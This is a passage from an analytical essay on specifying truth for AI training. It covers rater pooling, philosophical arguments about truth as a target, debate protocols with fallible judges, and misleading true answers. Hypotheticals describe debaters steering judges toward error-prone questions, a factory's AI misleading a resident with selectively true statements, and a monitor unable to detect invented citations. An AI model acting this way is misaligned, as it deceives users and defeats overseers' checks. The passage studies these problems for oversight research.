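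The point about the loss is correct, since a fact can influence training only through the labels. But a label can depend closely on a fact even though a person wrote it. People design thermometers and choose their scales, and the reading still rises when the room gets warmer. In LUNA25, the lung dataset with tissue-confirmed cancers, a pathologist who recorded cancer would normally have recorded something else if the tissue had been harmless. The radiologist who gave the 4 mm nodule a 3, however, would probably have given it a 3 whether or not it was cancer. Both labels follow somebody's operational criterion, but only the pathologist's carries much information about the tumour. Developers can sometimes take labels from outcomes, tests or proofs, which may depend on the facts more closely than any rater's opinion does.

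The critics are right that wanting the truth is not enough to make it the target of training. Training fits a model to the labels, which may match the facts closely, loosely or not at all. But the critics haven't shown that the rater's criterion is the only target an overseer can have, and an overseer needs some other target to judge a criterion bad.

### Pooling several raters

If one rater's verdict is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take the majority. Suppose three raters each judge whether a nodule is malignant, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

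0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The majority is thus right 89.6% of the time, although no individual rater does better than 80%.

A simple majority gives the best and worst raters equal votes. Weighting them by accuracy would be better, and Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate accuracy without knowing the right answers. In their example, anaesthetists assessed fitness for surgery by reading a standard form for each of 45 patients and rating the patient's health on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

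The Dawid–Skene model has three kinds of unknown, which the documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, sets out as follows:

- the true category z of each item, which is a latent variable;
- the prevalence π of each category, meaning how common it is among all the items;
- a table θ for each rater, which gives the probability of each possible rating for items of each true category.

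The tables allow for different kinds of error. A cautious radiologist might call 95% of cancers malignant but also 30% of harmless nodules, while a less cautious colleague might miss more cancers but call fewer harmless nodules malignant.

If the prevalences and tables were known, Bayes' theorem would give the probability of each category for an item. For every category, multiply its prevalence by the probability that each rater would give the rating they actually gave to an item of that category. Then divide by the total of these products over all categories:

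Pr(z = k, given the ratings) = (π for k × the raters' probabilities for k) ÷ (the sum of such products over all categories)

For example, suppose 30% of nodules are malignant. Rater A says "malignant" for 90% of malignant nodules and 10% of benign ones. Raters B and C are less accurate, and each says "malignant" for 60% of malignant nodules and 30% of benign ones. For one particular nodule, A says "malignant" while B and C say "benign". The product for "malignant" is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432, and the product for "benign" is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0343. The probability that the nodule is malignant is 0.0432 ÷ (0.0432 + 0.0343), or about 56%, so the model labels it malignant even though two of the three raters said "benign".

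In practice nobody knows the prevalences or the tables, so Dawid and Skene estimated them together with the categories. The method alternates between two steps, which Toloka, a data-labelling company, describes in the documentation of its own software. With a starting guess added, it works like this:

1. Guess the category of each item, for instance from the share of raters who chose it.
2. Treat these guesses as if they were the truth, and work out how common each category is and how often each rater made each kind of error.
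3. Use those figures in Bayes' theorem to calculate new probabilities for each item's category.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

This can work because patterns of agreement are evidence about accuracy. If A and B usually agree, C often differs from both, and their errors are independent, then C is probably the least accurate, since A and B would rarely make the same error by chance.

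The method also depends on an assumption about whether raters are more often right or wrong. If two categories are equally common, three raters who are each right 80% of the time will produce exactly the same patterns of votes as three who are each wrong 80% of the time. No number of votes can distinguish them, so something else has to rule out the second possibility. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) presents a software package for fitting the model, which by default makes a weak assumption that a rater picks the correct category about 60% of the time. This is usually reasonable, but it comes from the person using the model, not from the ratings.

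### When raters share a misreading

Both the majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model treat raters' errors as independent given the true category. This may not hold for raters who trained at the same hospital or learned from the same book. Suppose that all raters make the same mistake on 10% of nodules, perhaps because a kind of scar looks just like cancer on a scan. On the other 90%, each rater is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three raters is then correct on 0.9 × 0.896, or about 80.6%, of all nodules.

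| Number of raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misreading on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 89.97% |

Adding raters brings the result closer to 90% but never above it, because the vote on the misread nodules is unanimous and wrong. Part of the gap between the columns arises because the shared misreading lowers each rater's overall accuracy to 72%. If each rater were accurate enough on the remaining nodules to be right 80% of the time overall, three raters would reach about 87%, and the limit would still be 90%.

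The Dawid–Skene model can't correct this from the ratings alone, and it overstates the raters' accuracy because it treats agreement caused by their shared misreading as evidence of skill. Suppose the two categories are equally common and the shared misreading goes in both directions equally often. Three raters will then be unanimous on 56.8% of the nodules. If their errors were independent, that much agreement would imply that each was right about 82.6% of the time. With enough data, the model would therefore estimate their accuracy at about 82.6%, although it is actually 72%. It would also assign about 99% probability to every unanimous verdict, when only 81% of those verdicts would be correct.

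Pooling therefore works well against carelessness and personal quirks, but it doesn't change any criterion that all the raters share. A hundred people who classify mushrooms from one field guide will reproduce the guide's mistakes. To find out whether the raters share a misreading, an overseer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as biopsies of a few of the nodules on which everyone agreed.

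Statisticians who work on these models are often careful about what they have inferred. Dawid and Skene put "true" in quotation marks when they wrote of a patient's "true" response. Pullin and colleagues aim to estimate the true class of each item only "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, extend such models to allow for differences in item difficulty, and they call the result a "consensus category". That seems the right name for what ratings alone can establish. A consensus can be excellent evidence of the truth, but a developer who trains on it has still chosen the consensus as the label.

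### When raters are measuring the same thing

Even independent raters can't converge on a single truth if they are answering different questions. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to find out whether this is happening. They borrow from survey research, where statisticians have long treated an answer as a true value plus error, and separate the error in a label into three parts:

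label = true value + difficulty of the item + tendency of the rater + noise on the occasion

Even careful raters make mistakes on difficult items, such as "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. A rater's tendency persists from item to item, like the strictness of a harsh examiner. Noise includes effects such as tiredness, which may lead one person to label the same item differently on two days. The model adds these effects together to represent the rater's underlying inclination, then converts it into probabilities for the possible labels.

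All of this assumes that each item has one true value. Chew and colleagues also allow each rater to have their own true value, which is a shared value plus a stable personal deviation. Two people may consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, each applying their own standard without error. Averaging their labels would mix the two standards, so it wouldn't bring anyone closer to a correct answer.

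To choose between these views, Chew and colleagues look at where the disagreement comes from. Assuming a single true value is reasonable if the disagreement is concentrated on certain items and the raters otherwise behave alike, but doubtful if it comes from particular raters, or from particular pairs who regularly accept or reject each other's labels.

Chew and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which four raters had labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained why. Two months later the same raters reviewed the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them, and accepted about 90%. Chew and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in acceptance came from each source. On their statistical scale, the variance was 1.16 for the judge, 0.94 for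 the item, 0.23 for the pairing of judge and labeller, and 0.02 for the labeller.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single truth, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. In their ideal profile for individual truths, the variances for labellers and for pairings are far larger than the variance for items, but here both were smaller. Only the judges' variance was larger, and this might just mean that some people are more reluctant than others to approve a label. Such differences are also hard to estimate precisely with four raters.

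Chew and colleagues also have a more suggestive result, about ambiguous items. Labels on these items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, which isn't surprising, since the researchers identified ambiguity from the labelling patterns themselves. But raters had only about two-thirds of the usual odds of rejecting their own labels on these items. A natural explanation is that each rater had settled on one reading of an ambiguous sentence and answered correctly for that reading, in which case the problem is with the question rather than the raters.

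Chew and colleagues are cautious about what the test can prove. Two raters might regularly agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another when the two have many words in common. A split between groups might mean that one group is made up of specialists and the other of novices, in which case the specialists may be right. The test can also miss errors that all the raters share, because it only compares their answers with one another. If they all copied the same mistaken field guide, their answers would differ very little, and the test would give no reason to doubt that they were measuring a single true value.

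## The argument that a target without a test is not a specification

Tarski thought that nobody would ever find a general criterion for recognising true sentences, and he didn't regard this as a fault in his definition. Pragmatists, who judge an idea by the difference it makes in practice, object that a goal, unlike a definition, needs a way to tell whether it has been met. If overseers can't tell when an AI system has reached a target, they can only reward it for reaching something else that they can recognise.

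### Rorty on truth and justification

Rorty's *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* (1998; first published in 1995) starts from the principle that whatever makes no difference to practice should make no difference to philosophy. Someone with a specific doubt about one of their beliefs can settle it only by looking for reasons for and against the belief, which is also how they would find out whether the belief is justified. They cannot bypass those reasons and compare the belief directly with the truth. So when the question is what to believe now, assessing truth and assessing justification are "the same activity".

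The argument is about human inquiry, but it applies easily to AI. An overseer who wonders whether a molecule cures a disease can order a laboratory test, ask a chemist or wait for a trial. Each step shows how well the evidence supports the answer, but no further step lets the overseer check the answer against the truth itself. On this view, asking for the true answer is in practice the same as asking for the best-justified one.

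This argument is convincing about a single moment but less so about what to do next. Before Galle looked for Neptune through his telescope, its calculated position was already the best-justified answer available, so only someone who wanted the true position had a reason to keep looking. Similarly, a hospital with excellent evidence for a new drug still monitors the first patients closely, because its judgment could be justified and still be wrong, and the drug could harm them.

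A pragmatist can answer that the astronomers and the hospital want a belief that will still seem justified to a later audience with better evidence. This reasonably explains their behaviour, but justification was supposed to be a better target than truth because we can test for it now. Nobody can consult the later audience today, so the overseer again has a target without a test.

Considering only the present audience has a worse consequence. Rorty holds that a belief is justified to an audience when it meets that audience's standards, and concludes that pursuing the truth is no different in practice from trying to persuade. On this view, a system that persuaded its raters with a bad argument they couldn't fault would have done everything the overseer could ask of it.

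### The no-guidance argument

The philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reach a similar conclusion about the rule that one should believe something only if it is true. They argue from the structure of rules, first in *Against Content Normativity* (2009) and in more detail in *The Truth Norm and Guidance* (2010).

The argument starts with rules of the form "Do X when C". To follow such a rule, a person first forms a view about whether C holds, and then does X because of that view. "Buy when the price is low" works this way, since checking the price and buying are separate acts. But to follow the rule "Believe that the tumour is malignant when it is malignant", a person must first form a view about whether the tumour is malignant, so the rule can't help them form that view. Nor can it lead them to change their mind, because following it means believing whatever they have already concluded.

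The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* contrasts this rule with a subjective one, such as "believe only what you have evidence for". People can follow the subjective rule because it refers to evidence they have. An overseer could reward answers for being well supported, but that would be a different target from truth, since a well-supported answer can be false.

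The argument is weaker when the rule governs what a system says. A system that has assessed a tumour as malignant still has to choose what to say. The instruction "give the true answer" can affect that choice, because it rules out a comforting answer that the system believes is false. A system that follows the instruction will answer honestly, and its answer will be true if its assessment is right.

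An overseer who can't form a reliable view about a tumour can't follow the rule "reward 'malignant' only if the tumour is malignant", just as an investor who can't see prices can't follow a rule to buy low. The rule isn't circular, though, because rewarding an answer is a separate act from forming a view about the tumour.

Steglich-Petersen, in *The No Guidance Argument*, replies that a rule can guide people by specifying which considerations matter. He imagines someone who believes whatever is pleasant to believe. This person would ask whether a belief is pleasant, while someone who accepts the truth rule would ask whether it is true, so the two could end up with different beliefs. He concedes that the truth rule doesn't explain how to find the answer, and one could object that this is a very loose sense of "guidance". Still, the difference matters for raters, because one told to reward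 true answers will look at the scan, while one told to reward reassuring answers will think about how the patient will feel.

*Believing for truth and the model of epistemic guidance* (2022) questions whether following a rule requires applying it consciously. If following any rule requires an inference, and every inference requires following a further rule, nobody could ever start. The article proposes that truth guides a person's belief when the belief responds to the relevant reasons, so that the person would revise it if those reasons disappeared. In one example, a novelist named Lena believes that her first book is a great success and would believe so whatever the reviews said, so truth isn't guiding her belief even if she happens to be right.

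This account suits trained models quite well because it doesn't require a model to consult a rule. If a model's answer changes when the signs of cancer in a scan change, the model responds to reasons in roughly the article's sense. The article adds that a reason can guide only someone who has access to it. A model might detect a pattern that no radiologist can see. The truth could then guide the model's answers without guiding the overseer's rewards.

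### What speakers would lose without a norm of truth

The philosopher Huw Price answered Rorty in *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003). Price, also a pragmatist, accepts the test of whether truth makes a difference to practice. He argues that truth does make a difference, in how people treat disagreement.

Price distinguishes three norms that a speaker can break. A norm of sincerity makes it wrong to assert what one doesn't believe. A norm of justification makes it wrong to assert something without adequate grounds. A norm of truth makes it wrong to assert something false, even sincerely and with good grounds. He then imagines a community with the first two norms but no norm of truth.

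Suppose two radiologists in that community look at the same patient. One says the tumour is malignant and the other says benign. Both are sincere, and each has good grounds in the evidence they have seen. Neither has broken a norm, so neither has reason to think anything has gone wrong. They can let the matter drop, as two diners can when one prefers fish and the other lamb. Radiologists with a norm of truth can't do this, because at least one of them must be mistaken. This gives them a reason to compare evidence and argue, which is the "friction" in Price's title.

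If two AI systems give an overseer conflicting answers and the overseer requires only sincerity and justification, both systems might pass. An overseer who wants the truth knows that at least one answer is wrong, and so has a reason to investigate even before knowing how.

Rorty's defenders could reply that a different norm, such as a duty to justify oneself to anyone who disagrees, would create the same friction. But it is hard to explain why two people who are both justified should have this duty unless one of them may be wrong. Price's argument shows that a standard can change what people do before they have any test for it. But it doesn't provide the test, so his radiologists could argue for years without settling anything.

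### Two senses of "specification"

Much of this dispute comes from an ambiguity in the word "specification". It can mean a *standard*, which fixes which answers are correct, or a *procedure* for telling which answers are correct. How much the two differ depends on the question.

| Question | What would make "yes" correct | How anyone could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper cited in this footnote exist? | Somebody wrote it | Search the literature |
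| Is this 4 mm nodule malignant today? | Its cells can invade nearby tissue | Wait for it to grow, then take a biopsy |
| Is Goldbach's conjecture true? | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | Look for a proof, or check even numbers one by one, which could establish "no" but never "yes" |
| Did Julius Caesar have an even number of hairs when he died? | The number was divisible by 2 | No known way |

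If a specification is a standard, asking for the true answer specifies the correct one in all four rows, as long as the task requires only truth and the words are clear enough. Even the question about Caesar's hair has a fixed answer, although nobody will ever find it. Rorty's argument and the no-guidance argument don't count against this conclusion, because they are about what people can apply.

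If a specification is a procedure, "give the true answer" doesn't specify anything by itself. The claim that only verification remains would also be wrong, because devising a way to verify answers would be part of specifying them. Whether a question had a specification would then depend on the available instruments.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a precise version of this gap between a standard and a procedure. They consider a monitor that sees only a system's own records. Two cases leave identical records, but the system has met its goal in only one of them. The monitor must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one. Adding more monitors that read the same records doesn't help. Their example is a bibliography entry. A real paper and an invented one can both be listed with authors, a title, a journal and a year, so a checker needs to look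 outside the document. They report that about one in 277 biomedical papers early in 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist. The standard for those citations was clear, and anyone could have checked them by searching for the cited work.

Some philosophers have begun to separate truth as a guide from truth as the standard of correctness. Olsson, in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, applies a theory of rational goal-setting on which justification guides people better than truth, because they can achieve it more easily. Engel (2017), in *Replies*, accepts this but denies that it removes truth as the norm of belief, since truth can still be what makes a belief correct.

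Developers need both: a procedure to produce the rewards, and an independent standard by which to judge the procedure.

### What the judge of a debate rewards

Debate between AI systems shows how much a target can differ from the test used in training. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than truths against an equally capable opponent looking for flaws, so that the judge could reach the right verdict on questions the judge couldn't answer alone. They suggested telling the judge that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing". That instruction sets a standard, but the models learn from the verdicts, which depend on how the judge applies it.

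Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time, and Alice and Bob are debating the sum of 3, 9, 4, 7, 6, 2, 8 and 5. Alice correctly says 44, and Bob says 46. Bob has to back up his answer, so he splits the list and claims that each half adds up to 23. Alice accepts the first half and disputes the second. Bob splits that half again, claiming that 6 and 2 make 8 and that 8 and 5 make 15. Alice disputes the last claim, and the judge adds 8 and 5 and gets 13, which shows that Bob is wrong. Each split halves the list, so nine splits would reduce 1,024 numbers to a single pair.

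This works if the judge treats undisputed claims as correct and decides the whole debate on the disputed pair. But a conscientious judge might instead vote for the answer that now seems more likely, and that judge has learned only that 8 and 5 make 13. Bob's mistake doesn't prove that 44 is right, since Alice could be wrong as well.

Another judge may have noticed that the first speaker is usually right, and so believe the first speaker whatever the second one says. The first speaker then has no reason to split a sum into parts that somebody could check, because that only makes errors easier to catch. A third judge might accept every claim that nobody has refuted, which rewards whoever speaks last. All of these judges could sincerely be trying to follow the same instruction. The models would learn to argue differently under each judge, even though the numbers add up to 44 in every case.

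OpenAI researchers addressed part of this problem in the rules they were using by the end of 2019. When the debaters disagreed about a smaller claim, they held a shorter debate on that claim, and its outcome decided the larger one. Christiano also suggested that when nobody challenges a claim, the judge should assume the debater could have defended it in a debate one round shorter. How much a judge can safely infer from this is still open.

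Such rules add a procedure that the original instruction didn't contain. But the researchers preferred them to a rule that favours the last speaker because they expected true answers to win more often. They were using truth as a standard for choosing the procedure.

### Judges who err on at most a fraction ε of questions

Good debate rules don't help if the judge is wrong about the small questions that decide a debate. Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a larger computation. In principle, people could follow every branch of an argument and ask a human the small questions at the end, but this would take far too long, so the debaters choose which branch to follow. The shortcut is safe only if the full computation would have been safe, and systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe. Irving calls this a big issue, and he is particularly concerned about using such methods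 to automate safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

In 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, proposed a debate protocol that tolerates some of these errors. They assume that the human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, although nobody knows which ones:

Pr(the judge is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from the distribution μ

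The distribution μ gives the probability that each question comes up. If ε is 0.01, the judge gets at most 1% of questions wrong, weighted by that probability.

In this protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show it is false. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions under μ as unreliable. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

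The protocol does use the assumption this way, though it sounds unfair to Alice. Suppose Alice defends a false statement and would win only because the judge makes mistakes. If those mistakes cover no more than ε of the questions, Bob can mark those questions and put in the right answers. Alice's argument then fails, provided the debate would have reached the right result with a judge who made no mistakes. If both debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. The researchers are less sure what happens with debaters with limited abilities.

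The protection also makes some true statements lose. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 100 of them. If Alice's case depends on a single question, Bob marks it and she loses, even if she and the judge are both right. If she can support her case with 300 separate questions and needs only a majority, she still wins after Bob overturns 100.

Some truths may have no argument with that much redundancy. For example, suppose a judge can always say whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that a particular program will run forever, but has no proof of her own. Bob only has to mark the questions that bear on that program, which could be a tiny fraction of all questions about programs.

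The choice of μ is another difficulty. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions that people normally ask, while trained debaters steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. The judge would then be wrong in most debates, even though the assumption held for normal questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a similar danger in AI-generated research, where optimisation pressure means that the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers could observe which questions their trained debaters ask and use those as μ, but they would still be assuming that the judge is wrong on no more than ε of them.

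One objection to the protocol is that nobody can measure ε for the questions that matter most. Counting a judge's errors requires the right answers from another source, and debate is meant to help with questions that have no such source. This objection repeats the demand for a procedure, but it doesn't make the assumption meaningless. If the judge's verdict defined the correct answer, ε would always be zero, so a judge can be wrong about a question only if it has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the judge.

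The researchers have two suggestions. If μ is known, an overseer can give a sample of the questions to a larger team with more expertise and time, and compare the team's answers with the judge's. The comparison can reveal errors that more effort would correct. As with a panel of raters, it can't reveal errors that the team and the judge share, so the judge's true error rate could be above ε even if the measured rate is below it.

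Alternatively, an overseer can raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful tasks, then reduce it slightly. The researchers don't think this is a great option. It finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate while remaining useful, but the judge's actual error rate could be higher.

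## Questions that truth alone does not settle

The argument for asking for the true answer rests on two assumptions, that every question determines its own true answer and that a true answer is a correct one. Both hold for questions about Neptune's position and about most tumours, but they fail for many ordinary requests.

### Ambiguous and vague questions

Suppose a town council asks an AI system whether a river is polluted. The water is safe for swimmers but contains enough copper to harm young fish. The T-schema doesn't help, because it doesn't specify what "polluted" means. The answer is no if it means "unsafe for swimmers" and yes if it means "harmful to wildlife". Until the council chooses a meaning, its question doesn't have a single true answer.

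Vagueness can remain even after that choice. A trace of copper in a river does fish no harm and a large amount kills them, but at some concentrations in between, careful speakers would hesitate to call the water "harmful". Some philosophers think such words have an exact cutoff that nobody can discover, so there is a true answer even in these cases. Others think that calling the water harmful is then neither true nor false, or true only to a degree. A defender of the truth argument needs the first view only for borderline rivers.

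*Truthful AI* suggests that evaluators grade an ambiguous statement by scoring each interpretation for accuracy, then weighting the scores by how likely a listener is to interpret the statement that way. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. If four in five listeners think of height, the statement scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Vague statements such as "It will happen around 2pm" would also get a score between 0 and 1, representing a looser kind of accuracy. This is a reasonable way to grade, but the score depends on how listeners interpret the statement as well as on the facts. If most listeners thought of volume, the Everest statement would score below 0.5, so evaluators have to decide which listeners' interpretations to use.

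Even physics problems can be ambiguous and need clarifying before anyone can argue about the true answer. When OpenAI researchers used physics problems to test debate with human judges, the debaters were sometimes unsure what a problem was asking or which simplifications it allowed. The researchers added a "question-definer", who answered the debaters' queries about the wording but saw neither the debate nor the answer to the problem.

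### Choosing the better answer

The same researchers had judges decide which of two answers was better, rather than whether a claim was true, because they considered "true" too ambiguous. For example, France has no king, so people disagree about whether "The King of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false. Under the researchers' rules, a debater could propose an alternative to an opponent's answer, and the judge would compare the two. A judge who can't say whether "The river is polluted" is true can still see that "It is safe for swimmers but harms young fish" is a better answer than a plain yes or no.

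Comparing answers also helps when a question has many true ones. If someone asks "What should I know before I take this drug?", "It comes as a white tablet" is true, and so is a list of every symptom that anyone reported in any trial. Asking for the *complete* true answer works for "Who is coming for dinner?", because the guest list is short. The complete answer about the drug might run to hundreds of pages, which few patients would read, so a useful reply has to be selective. A bus driver needs to know that the drug causes drowsiness, while a pregnant patient needs to know whether it could harm the baby. A short reply written for the driver could look negligent to the pregnant patient even if every sentence in it is true. A critic of *Truthful AI* argues more generally that any simplified account is more accurate about some things than others, so the best one depends on what the listener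 cares about.

However, "better" is nearly as open to interpretation as "helpful". A judge could prefer an answer for being clear, brief or reassuring and still follow the instruction. In the original proposal for debate, judges had to look for the most useful *true* thing, so truth was an explicit condition. The later rule depends on judges caring about truth without being told to.

Picking a winner is also a bad way to judge probabilities. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 98% likely. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who later learns the truth and picks whichever figure was closer will choose the dishonest debater 98 times out of 100. The researchers therefore used a scoring rule based on how strongly the outcome favours one debater's figure over the other's:

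points to the debater whose figure was closer = ln(the probability they gave to what happened ÷ the probability the other debater gave to it)

The dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.98), or about 0.02 points, when the claim is true, and the honest debater gains ln(0.02 ÷ 0.0001), or about 5.3 points, when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater can expect about 2 points and the honest one about 10.6. So an overseer who eventually learns whether every claim was true still has to choose a scoring rule, and a bad one rewards exaggeration.

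### True answers that mislead

Suppose a factory upstream runs its own AI system, and a resident asks it whether the river is clean. The system replies, "Last week's tests found no lead." This is true, but the same tests found a lot of copper. The resident concludes that the river is clean, although the system never said so.

The narrow standard in *Truthful AI* would allow this reply because it covers what a statement claims, disregards how a particular listener reacts, and almost never requires a system to volunteer information. Evans and colleagues don't approve of such replies and suggest a remedy, truthfulness amplification, in which the user asks follow-up questions about the conversation itself. The resident could ask, "Would I change my mind if I spent a day researching this?" If an independent firm specialised in judging whether AI systems mislead people, the resident could also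 ask whether that firm would object to the last three minutes of conversation. If the firm had published enough verdicts, this question would have a clear true answer, and a system that answered falsely would violate the narrow standard.

This is a good reply for the defender of the truth argument, because it turns "Was that misleading?" into a question that truth can settle. But the resident has to think to ask it. The critic of *Truthful AI* also describes cases where it is hard to know what to ask. If a system says that Steve is the sort of man who would wear slippers to a baseball game, the listener will revise many guesses about Steve, some towards the truth and some away from it. Nearly any description of a person does this. Whether the remark was misleading depends on which facts about Steve matter to the listener, who may not have thought about that. A system that knew the listener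 well could work this out, but it could also predict when the listener wouldn't ask.

The critic also disputes a claim in *Truthful AI* that expressing less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as a negligent falsehood. If a system known for its expertise on rivers says it has no idea whether this one is safe, the resident will reasonably infer that the matter is complicated. If the system had strong evidence of danger, that answer would mislead the resident more than a slightly overconfident warning would.

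A ban on false statements might therefore change how a system misleads people, but not how often. The critic compares this to forbidding a chess program to checkmate with its queen. The program would still beat almost everyone by checkmating with other pieces. Users might even be worse off if the ban made them more trusting. The chess comparison assumes a system that gains something by misleading people, as the factory's might. If a system misleads only by accident, it has no reason to replace the banned falsehoods with true but misleading statements, and the ban should help. The critic's cases are thought experiments, so they don't show which kind of system is more common.

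### Designing an experiment

Some tasks ask for something other than a statement. If an overseer asks for an experiment that would reveal whether a model is honest, the system should produce a plan, and a plan isn't true or false. The T-schema doesn't apply because there is no sentence "p" to put in it. The overseer could also ask whether a particular experiment would reveal if the model is honest, and that question may have a true answer. But several experiments might qualify, and they could differ in cost, speed and the risk of a false alarm. Even an overseer who knew all these differences would still have to decide how much cost, speed and risk each matter.

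*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, describes a spectrum of tasks from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has succeeded. For a fuzzy task, such as identifying objects in images or deciding what a research paper implies, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

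Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they struggle to say exactly what makes something a bus. The paper treats *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where human judgement is also systematically flawed, as a greater concern. Two of its examples come from research on whether an advanced AI system is safe. Researchers can't safely give such a system the chance to cause serious harm just to see whether it would, so they study substitutes, such as its answers to honesty tests, and have to judge how much the results show. They then have to combine many uncertain findings into an overall probability that the system isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

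This category covers problems of both specification and verification. Whether a system is secretly pursuing its own goal may have a definite answer that people are bad at finding. Similarly, in the historical example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through the luminiferous aether, and they were wrong about a question that had a true answer. Such cases show only that verification is hard. The experiment is better evidence against the truth argument, because the overseer must say what makes one plan better than another before anyone can check which is better.

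Developers can avoid that difficulty by training the model on a substitute task. In one of the paper's examples, they want a model to design an experiment that reveals honesty, but train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Each prediction is right or wrong, and the developers hope that a model that predicts well will also design good experiments. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the training could fail even if every prediction is correct.

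### Splitting a task into checkable parts

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting a fuzzy research task into smaller parts is enough to make it checkable, because some of the parts will be fuzzy too. For example, someone assessing whether a new system is safe has to judge the relevance of an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model. Experts may disagree about this, but current methods rely on one person being able to judge each part clearly and correctly. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often they are in this kind of research.

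An overseer also has to recombine the judgements. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if a system is safe as if it is dangerous. Starting from even odds and treating the papers as independent, the overseer would calculate odds of 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of safety. But if all ten papers rely on the same untested theory of how AI systems behave, their results may not be independent. In the extreme case they count as a single result, and the odds are only 3 to 1. Every paper could be accurate, and the overseer could assess each one correctly, yet still be far too confident in the overall conclusion. This second problem is about verification, since the system is either safe or not.

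Splitting can also change what somebody said. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic way to find factual errors in peer reviewers' comments on papers. A language model rewrites each comment as a few explicit premises without seeing the paper. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" isn't true or false, but it presupposes that the paper reports no such tests. A second model then estimates how likely each premise is to be true according to the paper, and the lowest estimate becomes the comment's score.

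On comments about language-processing papers, this method was about as accurate as having GPT-5.5 read the whole paper for every comment, and cost between a quarter and half as much. But in a sample of its mistakes on those papers, the researchers traced 58% of the false alarms to the rewriting, where a premise had added to, redirected or blurred the reviewer's point. The method also did worse than GPT-5.5 when the researchers counted errors of judgement, such as raising an unimportant concern, which a reviewer can do even if every premise behind the concern is true.

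### Disagreement over which errors are factual

An overseer could try to separate factual questions from questions of judgement and use truth as the standard only for the factual ones. Song and colleagues had to draw a similar distinction when they classified the errors in 178 review comments that experts had marked as incorrect, with explanations. Two of the researchers independently labelled each error "factual", "judgement" or "unclear". They called an error factual if the reviewer claimed something about the paper that the paper didn't support, and a judgement error if the reviewer, for instance, misjudged a concern's importance.

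| | Second: factual | Second: judgement | Second: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: factual** | 47 | 12 | 6 |
| **First: judgement** | 5 | 70 | 5 |
| **First: unclear** | 1 | 9 | 23 |

The two raters chose the same label for 140 comments and different labels for 38. Of the 71 errors that at least one of them called factual, they agreed on only 47. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for the three labels and 0.70 for factual errors versus the other two labels combined.

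The two researchers agreed fairly well, and the figures don't show that people disagree about facts in general. In 21 of the 38 disagreements, one researcher had answered "unclear", meaning that the expert's explanation didn't settle the matter. Only 17 comments, about one in ten, were factual to one researcher and a matter of judgement to the other. The written guidelines may explain some of these, because they count an error about a *different* paper as one of judgement, although most people would call it factual. But the two researchers worked on the same team with detailed instructions, and people with less in common might well agree less.

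The choice of labels also affected the results. On the natural-science comments, PremiseCheck's area under the ROC curve was 0.70 when an error counted only if both researchers called it factual, and 0.63 when one researcher's label was enough. PremiseCheck was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 in the first case and slightly behind in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results don't establish which system is better. An overseer who wanted to know would first have to decide what counts as a factual error.

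### Questions about what someone wants

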